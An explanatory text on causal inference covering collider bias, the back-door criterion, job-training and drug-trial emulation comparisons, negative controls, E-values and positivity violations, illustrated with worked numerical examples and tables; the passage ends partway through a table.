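In an invented randomised trial of a drug, 20% of treated people and 60% of untreated people have high blood pressure a year later. After that, 10% of people with high blood pressure and 2% of everybody else have a stroke, whether or not they were treated. The drug therefore lowers the risk of a stroke from 6.8% to 3.6%. But if an analyst stratifies on blood pressure after treatment, treated and untreated people have the same risk in each stratum. The drug then appears useless, because it prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, which the analyst has held constant.

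It would be convenient if everything recorded before treatment were safe to include. The exception is a variable with two separate causes, one of which also affects treatment while the other affects the outcome:

A ← U → L ← V → Y.

L is called a collider because two arrows point into it. Suppose L is a visit to a clinic in the year before treatment. Some people go because they worry about their health (U) and some because they have a heart condition (V), and nobody goes for any other reason. Worried people accept treatment 80% of the time and others 20%, but worry has no effect on survival. The heart condition raises the risk of death from 10% to 40% but has no effect on who gets treated. The treatment itself does nothing. With 100 people in each of the four combinations of worry and heart condition, the results are as follows.

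| Group | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Visited the clinic | 180 | 48 (26.7%) | 120 | 42 (35.0%) |
| Did not visit | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 50 (25%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |

The raw comparison is correct, but stratifying by clinic visits biases the estimate. Among people who visited the clinic, the treatment appears to reduce the risk of death by 8.3 percentage points, and the standardised effect is −6.3 points. The bias arises because anyone who visited without being worried must have had the heart condition. Most untreated visitors were not worried, so 100 of the 120 have the condition, compared with 100 of the 180 treated visitors.

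The size of this bias depends on how strong the arrows are. If the treatment rates were 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20%, the false effect would shrink to 2.0 points. A variable can be both a collider and a common cause. If a clinic visit itself led some people to get treated and helped some to survive, the answer would be biased whether or not the analyst stratified on L. Recording the heart condition as well and stratifying on both would remove the bias.

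Judea Pearl's back-door criterion generalizes these cases. A set of covariates is sufficient if it contains no consequence of treatment and blocks every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A. Stratifying on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless the variable is a collider there. A collider blocks the path by itself, and stratifying on it or on one of its consequences can open the path.

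The rule works only if the diagram is right, and the arrows have to come from knowledge of the subject. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, Bulbulia (2024) suggests that researchers who are unsure about the arrows report several diagrams, with a separate analysis for each. He also advises them to assume that unmeasured common causes exist, even if they haven't drawn any. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, a 2023 review of 200 such studies, found that 94% listed the variables they adjusted for, but only 39% described how they had chosen them and 37% listed possible unmeasured confounders.

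Recording everything in sight is not a way out, even with no colliders about, since each added covariate also produces more empty strata.

### Job training: adjustment against an experiment

Researchers can occasionally check whether adjusted observational data give the same answer as an experiment that measured the same effect. Robert LaLonde made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). The National Supported Work programme had offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects and assigned places at random. In LaLonde's data, the 297 men who received the training earned $886 more on average in 1978 than the 425 who did not.

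He then replaced the 425 controls with men from two national surveys. The trainees stayed the same, so any change from the $886 estimate would be due to the new comparison group.

The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees, and they were older and much more likely to be married. Without adjustment, training appeared to reduce earnings by $8,870 or $15,578, depending on the survey. After LaLonde adjusted for all the covariates he had, including 1975 earnings, the estimates were −$805 and −$1,228. He also tried four smaller comparison groups that he picked from the surveys to resemble the trainees more closely. Across all six groups, the fully adjusted estimates ranged from −$1,228 to +$1,466, and without the experiment nobody could have known which to believe.

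LaLonde's regressions assumed straight-line relationships, so they had to extrapolate from men with steady jobs to men with hardly any work. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba thought this extrapolation was the problem. In *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (1999), they used the 185 trainees and 260 experimental controls whose 1974 earnings were on file. The experimental effect in this group was $1,794. They estimated propensity scores, dropped survey men whose scores were below the lowest trainee's, and compared the rest with the trainees by stratifying and matching on the score. Their estimates came close to the experimental effect, and they credited this to using only survey men comparable with the trainees.

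Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with ten methods, including several that use machine learning. Every adjusted estimate was positive with the Current Population Survey, and several were near $1,794, but the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Trimming the sample to people with close counterparts made the methods agree better with each other, but not always with the experiment. For the trimmed Panel Study sample, the experimental benchmark was $306 and all the adjusted estimates were negative, although too imprecise to rule out the benchmark. The methods also failed on LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks data on 1974 earnings.

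They also ran a placebo test, estimating the training's effect on 1975 earnings, which it could not have changed because it had not yet begun. With the experimental controls, the estimate was close to zero, as it should be. With the survey men, every method gave a large negative estimate, even after trimming and adjusting for 1974 earnings and the other covariates. So trainees were already earning much less in 1975, on average, than survey men who looked like them in the 1974 records.

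The estimates for 1978 could still be right, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, which the placebo analysis can't do, and that adjustment might be enough. But an unrecorded trait such as perseverance could also have produced the gap, and it could still affect earnings in 1978.

Another reason to distrust the good result from the Current Population Survey is that it probably owes something to errors that cancelled in the average. When Imbens and Xu estimated separate effects for trainees with different characteristics, the estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the untrimmed survey data. Trimming brought the survey estimates closer to the experimental ones, but they remained more spread out.

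Observational data can pass a placebo test. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote had used to study how the size of a prize affects later earnings from work. Players with large and small prizes differed somewhat before they won, perhaps because some bought more tickets or were more likely to answer the survey. But the data included earnings for the six years before the win, and the placebo tests supported exchangeability.

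### Drug trials and insurance records

We can't judge how well adjustment works in general from one training programme. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the team applied the trial's entry criteria to the claims and found patients who had started either of the drugs being compared. They matched the two groups on a propensity score, aiming for balance on more than 100 characteristics, and publicly registered the plan before comparing outcomes between the drugs.

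The table compares some of the results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate at which patients on the drug have the outcome, divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 favours the drug.

| Trial | Randomised trial | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
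| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure) | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| EINSTEIN PE (blood clots) | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Adjustment brought the estimated ratio closer to the trial's ratio in 21 of the 29 trials for which the published results allow this comparison, moved it further away in seven and made no difference in one. Across the whole project, the correlation between trial results and adjusted results was 0.82, and 66% of the adjusted estimates fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.

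The team chose trials that looked feasible to imitate, so these figures describe favourable conditions. Even so, the team could not always reproduce a trial's design with claims data. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 close imitations and 0.53 for the other 16. The team defined "close" after the fact, which may exaggerate the contrast. Two results are harder to discount, because the team produced them before the trial results were reported. Both agreed with the trials on all three of the project's measures.

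A trial and an analysis of claims data can disagree even if the patients were exchangeable. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, examined 29 of the pairs and found that three features of the trials accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance. In some trials, treatment began in hospital, where claims data don't record drugs. Others made patients stop their existing medicines at the start, which rarely happens in ordinary care, or tested slow-acting drugs, which patients outside trials often stop taking too soon. In such cases, the trial and the claims analysis estimate slightly different effects. This explanation is tentative because it comes from a search through 1,024 possible models with only 29 data points.

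The team did expect hidden confounding for a few trials. In place of the placebo group in three diabetes trials, it used patients on much cheaper, older drugs, and claims data contain little information about patients' wealth. One of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, found a ratio of 1.00, while the claims data gave 0.65 before adjustment and 0.81 after it.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found weaker agreement in a broader set of 106 pairs from 49 studies, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between observational and trial estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close imitations. The observational estimates were only 3% lower on average, because errors in the two directions nearly balanced. A single study can be much less accurate than that average suggests, since only 59% of the observational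 estimates were within 20% of the trial's. True agreement may be worse, because only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol and researchers may not have published imitations that matched their trials poorly.

### Testing for effects that cannot exist

The placebo test on 1975 earnings is an example of a negative control. The researcher picks an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected hidden causes probably do, and repeats the analysis with it. Any apparent effect is a sign of bias.

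The first hospital could have used past lung disease as a negative control, since smoking causes chronic lung disease and a heart transplant cannot change whether a patient had it five years earlier. If the hospital checked old files, it would find less lung disease among the critical patients who received hearts than among those who didn't, and would have reason to distrust its results. But if it checked for childhood fractures, it would probably find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the groups were comparable. A negative control can detect only hidden causes that also affect the control outcome.

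RCT-DUPLICATE is a rare test of how well such checks predict the right answer. The team examined 35 control outcomes, for which earlier research had established either no effect or an effect in a known direction, and 29 (83%) came out as expected. Five of the six imitations where the control outcome did not come out as expected still agreed well with their trials. In the imitation of TRITON-TIMI, a heart-drug trial, patients on the drug had 17% fewer hospital stays for pneumonia, where the team expected no difference, but the main result (0.88) was close to the trial's (0.81).

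Some imitations passed their control-outcome check but still did not match the trial's result. The imitation of IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, found no clear effect on pneumonia, the control outcome, as expected. But its main result was 1.13, compared with 0.85 in the trial, which would have led doctors to the opposite conclusion. IMPACT was one of the trials that required patients to stop their existing medicines, and a control outcome is not designed to detect that kind of difference.

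### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Another approach, sensitivity analysis, is to allow for a possible unrecorded cause and calculate how strong it would need to be to account for the whole estimate. Among the critical patients, for example, the risk of death was 72% without a heart transplant and 48% with one, a ratio of R = 1.5.

Suppose that transplants do nothing and that an unrecorded cause U multiplies the risk of death by r. Let p be the share of patients with U among those who got no heart, and q the share among those who got one. If b is the risk for people without U, the two groups have risks of b × (1 + (r − 1)p) and b × (1 + (r − 1)q), so the ratio between them is

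(1 + (r − 1)p) ÷ (1 + (r − 1)q).

For smoking, r = 2, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. This gives 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, so smoking accounts for the entire apparent benefit.

A researcher who has no data on U doesn't know p or q, but can ask what happens if U is k times as common in one group as in the other. For a given k, the ratio is largest when everybody in the first group has U, so that p = 1 and q = 1/k. Substituting these values gives the most that U could contribute:

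r × k ÷ (r + k − 1).

With r = 2 and k = 4, this bound is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 that smoking produced. Ding and VanderWeele established the bound in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). It also holds when U is not a yes-or-no variable.

To reduce the answer to one number, set r and k to the same value x and find the x at which the bound equals R. That means solving x² ÷ (2x − 1) = R, and the solution is

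x = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, named this the E-value. For R = 1.5 it is 2.37. A hidden cause that is 2.37 times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by 2.37 could just account for the whole estimate. A cause for which both numbers are smaller could not. One number can be smaller if the other is large enough, as with smoking, which only doubles the risk but is four times as common among patients without new hearts. For a ratio below 1, the researcher first takes its reciprocal.

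This reasoning goes back to a 1959 argument about cigarettes by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, which *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) recounts. Smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and some sceptics suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. The bound above can never exceed k, however large r is, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association. Nobody had found or proposed a gene with so large a difference. If the gene were equally strongly associated with smoking and with cancer, both risk ratios would have to be at least 17.5, the E-value for a ratio of 9.

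Most drug effects are far smaller than the effect of smoking on lung cancer, so their E-values are smaller too. The adjusted claims estimates for LEADER and ONTARGET were 0.82 and 0.83. If we treat these as risk ratios, which is reasonable when the outcome is uncommon, both have an E-value of about 1.7. Yet the LEADER trial found nearly the same benefit as the claims data, and the ONTARGET trial found none. The E-value could not have distinguished the two cases, because it depends only on the size of the estimate. To judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is likely, we need to know about the patients and how their doctors choose drugs.

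## Why does a stratum with no untreated records block the estimate?

Even when all the relevant variables are recorded, the effect within a stratum can be estimated only if the stratum contains both treated and untreated people. A hospital might record everything that matters about its heart patients but give every critical patient a transplant. It would then have no data on how critical patients fare without one, which it needs to estimate the average effect over all its patients.

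### What positivity requires

Hernán and Robins state the positivity condition as

Pr(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every l with Pr(L = l) ≠ 0,

both for a = 1 and for a = 0. Every stratum that has people in it must give each treatment some chance. The two probabilities in a stratum add up to 1, so Labrecque writes the same condition as 0 < Pr(A = 1 | L = l) < 1. The propensity score can be 0.01 or 0.99, but not 0 or 1.

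Positivity must hold only in strata that belong to the population of interest. If a researcher asks about non-critical patients alone, it doesn't matter that every critical patient received a heart transplant. Positivity must also hold only for the covariates that exchangeability needs. Hernán and Robins give eye colour as an example of one it doesn't need. If a hospital operated on all its blue-eyed patients, researchers could still use untreated brown-eyed patients to estimate what would have happened to the blue-eyed ones without surgery. They could not use untreated smokers in this way if the hospital had operated on all its non-smokers.

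*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) explains that a probability of zero is a different kind of problem from a very small one. Suppose one critical patient in 100 does not receive a heart transplant. A sample of 1,200 critical patients would include about 12 untreated patients, too few to estimate their risk well, but a sample of 120,000 would include about 1,200, which is enough. A small probability therefore makes estimation difficult, but more records help. If the probability of being untreated is zero, a sample of any size contains no untreated critical patients, and the problem is one of identification.

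Positivity can fail in the cases where exchangeability is easiest to defend. If a clinic gives a drug to everyone whose blood-test result is above a cutoff and to nobody else, stratifying on the result removes all confounding. But every stratum then contains only treated or only untreated people, so there is no comparison to make. Economists call studies of such rules regression discontinuity designs, and *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) gives them as its first example of data that satisfy exchangeability without positivity. Stratification would work better if the doctors made random exceptions to the rule.

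### Twelve critical patients, all with new hearts

In the original records, three of the 12 critical patients (Artemis, Apollo and Leto) did not receive a heart transplant. Suppose the doctors had given them transplants too. We know from the complete table of potential outcomes that Artemis and Leto would have died and Apollo would have lived, so the records would be as follows.

| Condition | Received a heart | Died | No heart | Died |
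| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Non-critical (L = 0) | 4 | 1 (25%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Critical (L = 1) | 12 | 8 (67%) | 0 | – |

The mean of Y^1 causes no difficulty. Both strata contain treated patients, and standardisation gives

E[Y^1] = 1/4 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.5,

as before. For the mean of Y^0, write x for the risk of death that the critical patients would have had without a transplant. Then

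E[Y^0] = 1/4 × 0.4 + x × 0.6 = 0.1 + 0.6x.

Standardisation would normally replace x with the death rate among untreated critical patients, but that rate is now zero deaths divided by zero people. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, trace the failure to the second line of the standardisation formula's derivation, where people who received a treatment represent their whole stratum. The first line remains true, but one of its stratum means is x, which is still unknown.

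The average effect is therefore

0.5 − (0.1 + 0.6x) = 0.4 − 0.6x,

and x appears nowhere in the records.

The average effect is not identified if two worlds can produce the same records and satisfy the same assumptions but have different average effects. Here, the non-critical patients are the same in both worlds. In the first, all 12 critical patients would have lived without a transplant, so x = 0. In the second, all 12 would have died without one, so x = 1.

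| | World with x = 0 | World with x = 1 |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Critical patients who die with a heart | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Critical patients who would die without one | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| E[Y^1] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E[Y^0] | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average effect | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Transplants kill eight critical patients and save none in the first world, but save four and kill none in the second. The hospital's files are the same in both worlds because they record Y^0, the outcome without a transplant, only for patients who didn't receive one, and every critical patient did.

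Both worlds also satisfy consistency and conditional exchangeability. In each world, the treated and untreated non-critical patients would have the same risk of death if given the same treatment. All critical patients were treated, so treatment doesn't vary among them and can't be associated with their potential outcomes. Exchangeability therefore holds in that stratum whatever x is, but it doesn't help, because the stratum has no untreated patients whose death rate we could use.

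If each patient represents a billion identical ones, x could be any fraction between 0 and 1, and the average effect could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.4. In the complete table, x is 8/12, which makes the effect zero.

The hospital has no outcome for anyone in critical condition who did not have the operation. Recording more covariates can help with a hidden cause such as smoking, but here it would only split the empty group into smaller empty groups.

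The damage depends on the size of the stratum. Critical patients are 60% of this population, so moving x from 0 to 1 moves the average effect by 60 percentage points. If they were 5% of it, the same ignorance would move the effect by only five. But the range is limited only because the outcome is death, which is either 0 or 1. For an outcome with no upper or lower limit, an average effect that gives any weight to the empty stratum could be any number at all, as *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) points out. (Narrowing the range is a subject of its own.)

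### A stratum with only untreated patients

Surgeons might instead decide that critical patients are too ill for the operation. Suppose that none of the 12 receives a heart and eight of them die. Now E[Y^0] is 0.5, and the gap is in the other mean. If z is the risk that critical patients would have had with a transplant, then

E[Y^1] − E[Y^0] = (0.1 + 0.6z) − 0.5 = 0.6z − 0.4.

The effect lies between −0.4 and +0.2. The arithmetic is the same as in the first case with the signs reversed, but different information is missing. When doctors operate on every critical patient, the hospital has no data on how dangerous it would be to leave them alone, whereas when doctors operate on none, it has no data on how dangerous the operation would be for people that ill.

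A population can have some strata with no untreated records and others with no treated records. Suppose doctors always operated on critical patients and never on anyone else. The mean death rate with surgery would then depend on an unknown rate for non-critical patients, and the mean without surgery would depend on an unknown rate for critical patients. Any comparison of the recorded death rates would be between critical patients and healthier ones. Stratifying by severity would not fix this, because no stratum would contain both treated and untreated patients.

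### The numbers that software returns

Standardising the altered records by hand leads to 0/0, so the calculation can't be completed, but statistical programs often produce a result anyway. The table shows what some common methods return for the 20 altered records and the value of x that would make each answer correct.

| Method | Estimated effect on the risk of death | Correct if x is |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
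| Unnormalised weighting, counting deaths | +0.40 | 0 |
| Normalised weighting | +0.25 | 1/4 |
| Regression with a severity indicator | 0 | 2/3 |
| Unnormalised weighting, counting survivors | −0.20 | 1 |

The four estimates span the whole range of possible effects, and their differences are not due to sampling noise. If the data contained a billion copies of each patient, each method would still return the same number, with a tiny margin of error.

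With unnormalised weighting, each non-critical patient has a weight of 2 because half of them received a heart, and each critical patient has a weight of 1 because all of them did. The treated patients have 2 × 1 + 1 × 8 = 10 weighted deaths, and dividing by all 20 patients gives 0.5, which is correct. The untreated patients have one death with a weight of 2, and dividing by 20 gives 0.1, so the difference is +0.4. The four untreated patients count as eight people, but the formula still divides by 20. The other 12 add no deaths, which has the same effect as assuming that they would all have survived without a heart.

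Hernán and Robins explain why this calculation can run without an error message. The weighting formula divides by Pr(A = a | L), the probability of the treatment whose mean we want. For a critical patient and a = 0, this gives zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined. But many programs weight each record by one over the probability of the treatment that this patient actually received. That probability can't be zero, since the patient did receive the treatment. The two versions are identical under positivity. Without it, the second version equals

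E[Y^a | L in Q(a)] × Pr(L in Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the set of strata in which treatment a is possible. Here Q(1) contains both strata and Q(0) contains only the non-critical one. The first average therefore covers all 20 patients and is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second covers eight of them and is 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1. Hernán and Robins conclude that the difference "has no causal interpretation", even under exchangeability, because it compares two different groups.

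The last row of the table shows that the result depends arbitrarily on how the outcome is coded. Coding survival as 1 and death as 0 should change only the sign of the effect. The weighted survival rate is 10/20 = 0.5 with a transplant. Three untreated patients survived, each with a weight of 2, so the rate without a transplant is 6/20 = 0.3. Transplants now appear to raise survival by 20 percentage points, but with deaths coded as 1, the same method and patients gave a 40-point increase in the risk of death. The 12 missing patients now add no survivors to the total, so the formula in effect counts them as dead.

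Normalised weighting removes this inconsistency by dividing each weighted total by the sum of its own weights. The treated weights add up to 20, so the risk is still 0.5. The untreated weights add up to 8, so the risk is 2/8 = 0.25, and the effect is +0.25 whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors. But the calculation compares 20 transplant recipients, 60% of them critical, with eight untreated patients, none of them critical. This is the confounding by severity that the weights were meant to remove. The answer would be correct only if critical patients without a transplant were no more likely to die than non-critical ones, which is medically implausible.

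Regression gives a more plausible estimate, zero. It weights each stratum by n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of patients and p is the proportion treated. The weight is 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2 for non-critical patients and 12 × 1 × 0 = 0 for critical ones, so the coefficient equals the difference among the eight non-critical patients. Zero is a legitimate estimate of the effect for those eight, but it applies to all 20 only if we assume that transplants also have an average effect of zero on critical patients. That assumption holds in the complete table, but the regression is correct only by luck, because it would also have returned zero if x had been 0 or 1.

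Adding the product A × L to the model lets the effect differ between strata. This corrects the regression's odd weights when every stratum has both treated and untreated patients, but it fails here because every patient with L = 1 also has A = 1. In these records the product is therefore the same column of numbers as L, and no program can estimate separate coefficients for two identical columns. Software usually drops one of them and continues. If it drops the product, the predicted risk for critical patients without a transplant is 2/3 and the average effect is 0. If it drops L, the predicted risk is 1/4 and the average effect is +0.25. Both models fit the 20 records equally well, and which one the analyst gets can depend on the order in which they listed the variables.

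A propensity score model can also hide the gap. Zivich and colleagues give a dataset of 246 people with two yes-or-no covariates, which make four strata. All 15 people in one stratum are treated. A logistic regression that includes both covariates but not their product can't reproduce that pattern exactly, and it estimates about a 6% chance of being untreated in that stratum. Because this estimate is above zero, the calculation still runs. Zivich and colleagues warn that the result depends on the extra assumption that the model is right.

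They also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. With a minimum of ten people in each final branch of a tree, the estimated probabilities were close to those from the logistic regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could return a probability of exactly zero, and the weighting formula broke down. Whether the analyst saw an error therefore depended on the minimum branch size, even though the same 15 people had no comparison group in either case.

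*Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate* (2025) likewise warns that the average effect on the treated is not identified when some treated people have no comparable untreated people, even if the estimator produces a number.

### A programme that ordinary hospitals never ran

Labrecque shows how easily a reader could accept such a number without question. In his invented example, the raw death rates were 2.3 per 1,000 births with the prenatal programme and 2.6 without it. Suppose that the programme was not randomly assigned to hospitals. Tertiary hospitals, which provide specialist care, tend to have better results, so the researcher stratifies by type of hospital and finds the following death rates.

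| Type of hospital | With the programme | Without it |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Tertiary | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Non-tertiary | no hospitals | 2.9 |

The programme made no difference in tertiary hospitals. Its effect in the others is unknown, because none of them used it. If the researcher skips the table and fits a regression that adjusts for type of hospital, the result is an effect of 0 per 1,000. Nothing in that result shows that it describes only tertiary hospitals, so a health ministry could easily conclude that the programme is useless everywhere.

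If the programme has the same effect in both types of hospital, zero is the right answer for all of them, and Labrecque says the researcher would then simply be lucky. But the effect could differ. Non-tertiary hospitals start from a higher death rate, so they may have more to gain. They may also have fewer staff to carry out the programme.

We can work out how much depends on this. Half of Labrecque's hospitals ran the programme. The other half had an average rate of 2.6, midway between 2.3 and 2.9, so if all hospitals are the same size, half of those without the programme were tertiary. Non-tertiary hospitals are then a quarter of the total. Write m for the death rate they would have with the programme. The average effect over all hospitals is

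0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (m − 2.9).

If the programme brought them down to the tertiary rate of 2.3, the average effect would be −0.15 deaths per 1,000 births, which is half the size of the raw difference. If it had no effect on them, the average effect would be zero.

The weighting methods again give different estimates from the regression. Normalised weighting gives −0.15, because it uses the tertiary hospitals' 2.3 as the rate all hospitals would have with the programme. Unnormalised weighting gives about −0.73, more than twice the raw difference, because the non-tertiary hospitals contribute no deaths to the programme's side of the comparison. A researcher who ran all three might suspect a problem that the regression alone would not reveal.

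### Patients treated before the second drug existed

*Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* (Lefort, Sharmin and colleagues, 2022) shows what can happen when researchers ignore this problem in real data. The study compared two drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod, for the form of multiple sclerosis in which symptoms flare up and then subside. It combined patient records from the international MSBase registry and the Danish and French national registries.

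Fingolimod came into use later than natalizumab, so the main analysis included only patients who started either drug on or after 1 January 2011, when doctors could choose between them. Of these 5,148 patients, 1,989 were on natalizumab and 3,159 on fingolimod. The team then repeated the analysis after adding patients who had started earlier, when fingolimod was unavailable. This raised the total to 7,118 and nearly doubled the number on natalizumab, to 3,726.

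They adjusted for age, sex, disability, recent relapses and several other characteristics in two ways. Inverse probability weighting estimates the effect in all patients. Matching pairs each natalizumab patient with a fingolimod patient who has a similar propensity score, and estimates the effect in people like those who took natalizumab. They also counted outcomes in two ways, over the whole follow-up or only until the patient stopped the drug.

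The table shows the main analysis's conclusions and the estimates with the earlier patients included. Each pair of numbers gives the ratio of natalizumab to fingolimod, first for the whole follow-up and then for only the time on the drug. A ratio below 1 favours natalizumab for relapses and worsening, while a ratio above 1 favours it for improvement.

| Outcome | Main analysis | Earlier patients included, weighted | Earlier patients included, matched |
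| :--- | :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Number of relapses | natalizumab better | 0.92 / 0.78 | 1.49 / 0.95 |
| Time to first relapse | natalizumab better | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| Disability worsening | no clear difference | 0.88 / 1.02 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Disability improvement | natalizumab better | 0.89 / 1.01 | 1.07 / 1.23 |

The main analysis had a few exceptions to these conclusions, mostly when the team counted outcomes over the whole follow-up. The matched count of relapses changes most strikingly. With the earlier patients included, natalizumab patients appear to have had 49% more relapses than fingolimod patients over the whole follow-up (95% confidence interval 36% to 65%). A doctor who relied on that figure would choose fingolimod, which the main analysis found to be worse at preventing relapses.

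Weighting hardly changed the results for relapses, but it did affect the results for disability. Lefort and colleagues found substantially lower estimates for worsening than in the main analysis, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The advantage in disability improvement also disappeared. *The effectiveness of natalizumab vs fingolimod* (2021), a weighted reanalysis of a smaller sample from the same registries, found a ratio of 1.4 for improvement and 0.77 for the relapse rate on treatment. With the earlier patients included, the corresponding weighted estimates were 1.01 and 0.78. The relapse estimates are almost the same, but the benefit for improvement is gone, so a reassuring result for one outcome doesn't guarantee a reassuring result for another.

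Lefort and colleagues concluded that violating positivity affected the results more than any other choice they examined, including whether to match or weight. The true effects are unknown, so the study can't show how far off each estimate was. Adding 1,970 patients also changes the population, and the effect might be somewhat different in the larger group. But that difference is unlikely to explain a ratio of 1.49, when weighting the same patients over the same follow-up gave 0.92.

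The propensity score did not include the date a patient started treatment, so each group compared could include patients on both drugs. A natalizumab patient from before 2011 could be matched with a fingolimod patient of the same age and disability from several years later. That would be harmless if the date had no bearing on relapses among otherwise similar patients. If the care of multiple sclerosis or the recording of relapses changed over those years, leaving out the date causes confounding. Including it would remove the confounding, but every stratum from before 2011 would then contain only natalizumab patients.

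## Is a stratum empty by rule or by chance, and how often does it happen?

A stratum of multiple sclerosis patients from before fingolimod was available contains nobody on that drug, and a bigger registry would not change that. This is a structural violation of positivity, in which some people could not receive one of the treatments. A chance violation occurs when the sample is small and nobody in a stratum happened to receive one of the treatments.

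Daniel Westreich and Stephen Cole drew this distinction in a 2010 commentary, *Positivity in Practice*. A structural violation of positivity makes the effect unidentifiable. With a chance violation, the effect is still identified, but it can't be estimated by stratifying the sample at hand. A gap in one sample could be either kind of violation.

### One table, two explanations

The dataset of 246 people from Zivich and colleagues has two yes-or-no covariates, V and W.

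| Stratum | Treated | Untreated |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| V = 1, W = 1 | 17 | 50 |
| V = 1, W = 0 | 38 | 26 |
| V = 0, W = 1 | 75 | 25 |
| V = 0, W = 0 | 15 | 0 |

Two populations could have produced this sample. In one, people with V = 0 and W = 0 always receive the treatment. In the other, each of them has a 1% chance of going untreated, but everyone sampled from this group happened to be treated.

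Chance alone could plausibly leave this stratum with no untreated people. If each person has a 1% chance of going untreated, all 15 people will be treated in 86% of samples with 15 people in this stratum (0.99^15 = 0.86). With a 5% chance, this happens in 46% of samples, and with an 18% chance, in about 5%. Finding 15 treated people and no untreated ones is therefore weak evidence that a rule caused the gap.

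Only a much larger sample would help. If the true chance of going untreated is 1%, the stratum needs 299 people for a 95% probability of including at least one untreated person. The stratum makes up 6% of the sample, so the whole study would need about 4,900 people. If all 299 turned out to be treated, the researcher would still know only that the chance of going untreated is probably below 1%. It is usually quicker to ask the doctors why they treated these patients.

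### Rules that empty a stratum

Treatment guidelines are a common cause of structural violations. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from stroke care. According to the paper, current guidelines generally make patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke ineligible for thrombolysis, which dissolves the clot with drugs. Patients without a blockage in a large blood vessel are generally ineligible for thrombectomy, which removes the clot mechanically. A researcher who compares the two treatments and adjusts for the time since the stroke will find no thrombolysis patients beyond 24 hours. The paper describes an adjusted estimate for patients who arrive that late as "extrapolating into emptiness".

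Few rules are absolute. Doctors avoid giving penicillin to patients with a known allergy, but they sometimes make mistakes, so the probability that these patients receive it is slightly above zero. Zivich and colleagues still treat this as a structural violation, because their definition requires each probability to exceed some small positive number. They leave it to subject-matter experts to judge whether such mistakes are common enough to learn from.

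Labrecque, Poole and Stang (2025), in *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*, found it surprisingly hard to think of people who had no chance at all of receiving a treatment. They discuss several reasons why the chance may be zero or nearly so, and each has different consequences:

- Nobody can fit an intrauterine device in a person who has no uterus. For that person Y^1 has no meaning, so there is no missing number to look for.
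- Doctors should not give clozapine, which can severely lower the white blood cell count, to people with a history of bone marrow suppression. Y^1 does have a meaning for these patients, but hardly anyone observes it, because the drug could seriously harm them.
- Nobody could get a COVID vaccine in 2019. Researchers could observe Y^1 for similar people a few years later, although other things had changed by then too.

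### How covariates multiply strata

Chance violations become more common as strata get smaller, and each new yes-or-no covariate doubles the number of strata. Ten of them make 2^10 = 1,024. If a stratum has n people and each has probability p of being treated, the probability that it lacks one of the groups is

p^n + (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this formula to a study of 5,120 people, spread evenly over the strata.

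| Yes-or-no covariates | Strata | People in each | Strata lacking a group, if half are treated | Strata lacking a group, if a tenth are treated |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 7 | 128 | 40 | almost none | 1.5% |
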